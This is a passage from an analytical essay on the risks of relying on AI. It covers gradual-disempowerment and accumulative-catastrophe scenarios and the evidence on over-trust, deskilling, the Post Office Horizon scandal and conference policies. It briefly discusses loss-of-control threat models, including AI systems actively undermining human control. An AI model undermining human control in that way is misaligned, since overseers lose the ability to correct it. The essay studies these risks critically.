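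As AI improves, people could end up reshaping tasks to suit machines either less or more. A simple program needs its work laid out as a list, like the sentencing rules in Brey's example. A program that reads ordinary prose can take in a full account of the crime and the offender, which removes one reason for writing the list. But other pressures to adapt to machines grow. Kulveit and colleagues expect that once AI systems create and pass on much of culture, whatever they can easily understand and transmit may spread at the expense of the rest. Writers and artists might cater to AI audiences, much as they already cater to social media's recommendation algorithms.

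Standards of knowledge could change too. Suppose a program wrote a correct proof too long for anyone to read, and a second program checked every step. If mathematicians came to want only that verification from a proof, and stopped looking for versions a person can follow, they would have adapted their idea of mathematical knowledge to what machines produce.

### Whether the two dangers compete

Cappelen and colleagues think that if science stalls before AI becomes extremely powerful, safety research should turn to less dramatic harms, such as misinformation and "enfeeblement", which is close to Fjelland's concern. If science does not stall, adapting to machines may be one way people lose control.

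Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control over society through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without a sudden takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labor, and workers spend their wages on things people want. States have educated their citizens and given them political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, these reasons to serve people weaken. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and the winners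 can use their wealth to influence the laws that might restrain them. Eventually, people might be unable to get what they need to live.

This account of how computers could "rule" is more complete than Fjelland's, but it assumes machines that compete with people in almost all intellectual work, which he says will never exist. The argument may not need such a strong assumption. Kulveit and colleagues observe that people already use AI for songs, stories and pictures that fall short of the best human work, because it is cheap and adapts to each customer. Institutions could likewise save money by handing decisions to machines that are worse than people at making them, which could lead to a limited form of disempowerment without AGI.

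Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Her example is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost every activity. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations have been building up for years, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

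Dependence on AI helps explain why a blackout does so much damage in this scenario, though it is not one of the five risks. Fjelland's degeneration effect would make the damage worse, because people would have to manage without the machines after years of not practicing. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Although the pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, it does little to show that the world could not recover from one.

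Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, whereas people usually interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. Jedlička calls this omission technological determinism, the fault Fjelland found in Kevin Kelly. Kulveit and colleagues had already asked why people would not notice and stop the process. They answered that each remedy depends on another part of society under the same pressure, as when workers look for protection to a state that AI companies already influence. Their answer explains how resistance could fail, but it does not show that it would.

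Over-trust and loss of skill would also weaken the defenses against a sudden loss of control. Cappelen and colleagues describe human supervisors as one of several fallible safeguards, and a supervisor who no longer knows how to do the work is even more fallible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control to include both "passively ceding control" and AI systems actively undermining human control.

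The two dangers could still compete for attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recounts that Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the preoccupation with extinction, questioned in 2023 how seriously to take such worries. Other critics say that these worries divert people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024, recruiting 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, as a cause of immediate harm or as beneficial, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to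 keep the writing uniform. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes or, in the later studies, how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The same rating for immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and did not change reliably in the third. In the second study, however, the headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce the drop. Extinction may grip people less than critics of talk about it fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test on 1,063 people in which messages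 about existential risk mobilized them least, and messages about risks to jobs and children mobilized them most.

Survey respondents can rate both kinds of harm as serious, but a regulator has to divide one budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. The immediate harms that most worried their participants were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. Loss of skill and the remaking of tasks are slower and less newsworthy, so they may be easier to crowd out.

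## What the evidence shows about trust, skill and institutions

Over-trust is easier to study than slow changes in skills or institutions because its effects can appear within hours. Fjelland used two accidents to illustrate blind trust in technology. US investigators reported on both, and only one of the accidents supports his point well.

### Over-trust

On June 10, 1995, the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. As Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues recount in *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident* (2003), the ship's GPS receiver had lost its satellite signals shortly after departure and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading. The autopilot took its position data from the receiver. The ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. No one was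 hurt, but according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The probable causes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), included the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system and the cruise line's failure to train them in it. A more ordinary lapse also contributed to the grounding. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* explains that nobody had reset the shallow-water alarm from 0 to 3 meters on leaving Bermuda, so it could not sound. The grounding is clear evidence of over-trust but weaker evidence of the degeneration effect, under which Fjelland lists it.

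The other accident Fjelland describes is the crash of a flight from Newark to Buffalo, which he dates to February 12, 1989. His description matches Colgan Air flight 3407, which crashed on that day in 2009, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The autopilot was holding the plane's altitude while the captain slowed down to land, so it kept raising the nose as the speed fell. For 18 seconds the instruments showed the speed approaching the warning threshold, and neither pilot reacted. The control column then shook to warn them, and the autopilot disconnected. The plane was not yet close to stalling, but the captain pulled the column back when he should have pushed it forward, and the NTSB concluded that this caused the stall.

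In *Loss of Control on Approach, Colgan Air, Inc*, the NTSB gives the captain's response as the probable cause. It lists four contributing factors, none of which is automation: the crew's failure to monitor airspeed, their conversation during a phase of flight when the rules forbid it, the captain's poor management of the flight, and the airline's inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions. It is also not clear that the captain lost a skill. According to the NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022), he had never built a good foundation in instrument flying, and nobody had adequately addressed his weaknesses.

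The pilots may still have watched the speed less closely because the autopilot was on. But another Colgan crew, flying without the autopilot, later let their speed fall until the same warning went off, and their captain recovered the plane. The NTSB recommended better training and also more automation in the cockpit, in the form of an additional system to warn pilots of low speed.

Google's flu tracker, which Fjelland cited in 2020, overestimated flu levels in 100 of 108 weeks (Lazer et al., *The Parable of Google Flu*, 2014). These errors show over-trust only if someone relied on the estimates when better figures were available.

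An experiment can separate the effect of bad advice from the other causes of an accident. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. The researchers gave half the doctors unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

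Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it got about 62% of the three cases with flawed advice right. Many doctors therefore either ignored the bad advice or recognized that it was wrong.

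The trial was small, and its AI was wrong half the time, much more often than a hospital would knowingly accept. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. But the doctors had training, time and other sources to consult, and the errors still misled some of them. Over-trust is the best supported of the three claims, because the trial used random assignment and a similar failure occurred on the *Royal Majesty*.

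### Doctors working without the program

The most direct evidence that professionals get worse after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, where programs mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a program in late 2021. The date of each examination then determined whether the program was on, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before the change, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after it, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without the program.

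The fall of six percentage points is large, but the study was not an experiment, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The centers carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection fell most at the centers that had started with the highest rates, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

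The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so they probably didn't forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the program was off. If so, they had developed a habit of relying on it, and their skill may have been intact.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in Bergen that fits this explanation. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without a polyp-detection program, then with one, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before using the program, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterward. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5%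 and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was reliably better or worse at the end than at the start.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using the program. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the program because it did not improve their results. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill.

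Other medical evidence of lost skill is thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with a detection program did better in their later examinations, but it compared only six doctors.

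### Students and programmers

Fjelland worried more about people who never acquire a skill because a chatbot does the exercises for them. Randomized experiments have tested this. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave a chatbot to some of about 1,000 high school students in Turkey while they practiced mathematics. One version behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and another followed teachers' instructions to give hints and hold back the answer. Compared with students who had only their books and notes, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems, and those with the version that gave hints scored 127% higher.

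The students then took an exam without help. Those who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as the group without AI. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, as Fjelland had feared. But the tutor group's scores suggest that the harm came from getting the answers too easily.

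The AI company Anthropic found something similar among adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library and let half of them use an AI assistant. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterward, compared with 67% for the others. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain the code or the ideas behind it tended to do well on the quiz, while those who had it write everything did badly.

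Both experiments tested people soon after the task, so they measured what people had failed to learn in a short time. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, over a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among users with no link to the main international student contests, but not among users with such a link. Among newer users who reached the university contest, those who shifted more toward AI tended to do better where AI was forbidden. The study inferred AI use from patterns in people's work and did not assign it at random, so the results may reflect ambitious programmers using AI differently.

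Trials of AI tutors published in 2026 produced conflicting results on student learning. Google DeepMind (2026) found in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress there. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors at a US university, and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found in *One Click Away* that students in 18 Tennessee middle schools seldom used the AI tutor in their practice software, and that the software brought small gains, about as large as it brings without a tutor.

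The trials differ in country, age group, subject and program, so they can't show why one tutor helped and another did harm. Teachers led the work in Sierra Leone, which may have stopped students from having the chatbot do the exercises for them. The gain there rules out a general claim that learning with a chatbot makes people ignorant.

### Whether people with AI still do better

A loss of unaided skill may be acceptable if people do better with the machine and nearly always have it. The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that detected an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* compared 17,604 examinations and found a smaller difference, with detection rates of 29.5% with AI and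 27.3% without it. It found no advantage for advanced adenomas.

In the Polish centers, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before they had the program. A trial may therefore exaggerate AI's benefit if doctors who use AI on other days perform the unaided examinations. Working with AI may make these doctors less attentive when it is off, which would lower the detection rate that AI is compared with.

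Evidence from medical diagnosis complicates the case for keeping people in charge. *Tool to Teammate* cites an earlier study in which doctors using a language model did significantly worse than the model alone. Fjelland warned that people would replace something that works well with something inferior, but in this study the doctors' involvement made the result worse. They may have trusted the model too little, in which case a campaign against over-trust would not have helped them.

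None of these studies shows much about lasting change. A doctor's detection rate that falls for three months may recover in the fourth or keep declining for years. Short studies of experienced people also miss what happens when a profession trains newcomers who have never worked without AI and then relies on them to supervise it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of chatbot use show people applying abilities they already have, not whether they are forming new ones. It concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. To find out, researchers would have to follow trainees for years and regularly test them without AI.

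### The Post Office and its computer

The evidence for the third claim, that institutions remake tasks and standards to suit machines, has to come from history because nobody can assign legal systems at random. The best example is Horizon, an ordinary accounting program supplied by Fujitsu, which the British Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offenses in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

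In *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could make branch accounts show false shortfalls and that its original version was "not remotely robust". Fujitsu staff had also been able to change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. An earlier judgment in the same litigation described how the system had changed subpostmasters' work. To move on to the next accounting period, they had to accept Horizon's figure and either make up the difference or agree to settle it later. The screen had no option to dispute the figure, so anyone who disagreed had to call a helpline.

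The law of evidence had changed too. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing this rule, partly because computers had become so complex that certifying them was increasingly impractical. Parliament repealed it in 1999, with effect from 2000. Courts then went back to presuming that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence that it was not, a rule judges had developed for devices such as speedometers and traffic lights.

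Unlike Brey's example of the sentencing list, this case offers evidence that lawmakers changed a standard because of the machines, since Parliament removed a test that computers could not easily meet. A defendant could still challenge the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs that might have supported a challenge.

The presumption explains only part of the scandal. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. Concealing a machine's errors is different from trusting it too much, but the presumption made concealment more effective, because a court that heard nothing about the bugs could take Horizon's figures as correct.

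Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute in May 2024, and Scotland passed its own law soon afterward. Reform of the presumption has been slower. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on computer records in criminal trials in January 2025, more than five years after the High Court's findings.

### A conference that asks for explanations

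Institutions can also respond to machines by asking more of people. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 that allow authors and reviewers to use AI. Its program committee (2026) writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission therefore needs a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and no one may submit more than five.

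Until recently, a correct and original proof was good evidence that its authors understood it. Because a program can now supply the proof, the committee chose to test understanding separately rather than accept correctness alone. It asks the author to explain the proof, which is close to the test Fjelland favors.

It is uncertain whether the rule will work, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and somebody has to watch the videos. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. At ten minutes each, the videos would run for about 278 hours. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) describes a similar proposal for hiring. A group of theory faculty wants committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands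 them.
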